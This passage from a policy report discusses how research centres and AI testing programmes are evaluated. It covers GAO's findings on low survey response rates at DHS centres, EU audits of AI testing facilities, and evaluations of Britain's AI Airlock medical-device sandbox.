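Two years later, GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) examined MITRE's Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which both work for the Department of Homeland Security. After each project, the department asks the official who managed it to rate the centre on 11 measures, from "unsatisfactory" to "exceptional", but many officials did not reply.

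| Financial year | Replies about MITRE's centre | Replies about the Operational Analysis Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34 of 46 (74%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| 2020 | 47 of 76 (62%) | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| 2021 | 35 of 42 (83%) | 18 of 31 (58%) |
| 2022 | 44 of 58 (76%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| 2023 | 23 of 50 (46%) | 25 of 54 (43% according to GAO, though these counts give 46%) |

Even if all 23 officials who replied about MITRE's centre in 2023 were satisfied, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 46% to 100%, depending on what the other 27 thought. Federal guidelines suggest that when an agency expects a response rate below 80%, it should plan to study whether non-respondents differ from respondents. Only two of the ten rates in the table reached 80%, but the office in charge had never done such a study. Its staff cited higher priorities and said they knew from experience why people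 did not reply. GAO answered that knowing the reasons does not show whether the results are biased.

The office had also stopped fully analysing officials' written comments. In its 2022 assessments, three ratings fell partly short of the standard and the office explained none of them. It heard more about successes than failures, partly because the centres themselves supplied 12 to 14 case studies of their work for each five-year review. Only one of 17 project managers GAO interviewed had told the office how the finished work was used.

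GAO recommended that the office review a range of results, including disappointing ones, and suggested choosing some projects at random. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in September 2026. If a laboratory runs 20 tests a year, the funding agency doesn't need to sample them. It could telephone every developer and the hospitals that use its product six months after the test and ask what they had changed.

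### Published evaluations of AI testing programmes

Outside evaluators have studied the two completed rounds of Britain's AI Airlock and the EU programme that helps pay for AI testing facilities. The published summaries contain no measure of whether the tested products became safer or harmed fewer people.

#### The European facilities

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the EU's targets for AI investment were "too vague and not updated". According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the auditors also criticised missing performance indicators and a lack of checks on projects after they ended. The European Commission (2024) replied that its AI infrastructure, including the testing facilities, was fully operational and would soon show its full benefits, but the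 fact that a facility is open does not show that it has achieved what it was funded to do.

*Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) assesses the whole programme from 2021 to 2024 for the Commission. It addresses 38 questions using surveys, interviews, case studies and a public consultation. By the end of 2024 the programme had committed €3.02 billion to more than 600 projects, and over 55,100 businesses and 25,800 public organisations had engaged with it. The evaluation lists the AI testing facilities among the programme's major achievements. The benefits it highlights for participants and users are mostly economic and include a better market position, more contacts and stronger organisations.

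They also measured the cost of applying, which funders tend to overlook. The organisation leading an application spent 3.12 to 3.85 months of staff time on it, plus €31,100 in other expenses. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, spent 1.8 to 2.2 months. A full account of a testing programme's costs would include the time spent on all applications, including unsuccessful ones.

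#### The AI Airlock

The University of Nottingham evaluated the Airlock's pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. To help the regulator improve the programme as it ran, the evaluators focused on how people experienced it. They held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, observed meetings and workshops, and analysed documents and surveys. Participants thought the selection was fair and valued working directly with the regulator, but wanted more time.

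The pilot's own projects came closer to measuring safety. AutoMedica, one of the four companies that finished, put 436 medical questions to a tool that bases its answers on official clinical guidelines. None of the tool's answers were invented, compared with 23 from a baseline model. This is good evidence that the tool's rate of invented answers on similar questions is below about 0.7%. Another project monitored the use of AI on 180 reports at two hospital sites and found that staff at one site relied on the AI too heavily, partly because of tiredness and time pressure. Tests on stored records alone would not have revealed this problem.

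Outsiders have reason to be cautious about these results because the regulator did not examine the test data. The regulator also acknowledged that a Philips project had tested a language model's output using records from the model's training data. A second laboratory could have repeated such tests using records the model had not been trained on.

The second round ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven participants chosen from 51 applicants. The participants carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and analysed the results themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The research agency Woodnewton evaluated this round through interviews, observation and surveys. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) summarises the findings as strong satisfaction with the programme and a wish for it to produce clearer regulatory guidance.

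The UK health department has funded a third round for three years from April 2026. That is long enough for a staged roll-out, in which the regulator would choose the first entrants by lottery from qualified applicants. A year later, it would have an outside laboratory test the products of both the applicants chosen and those not chosen.
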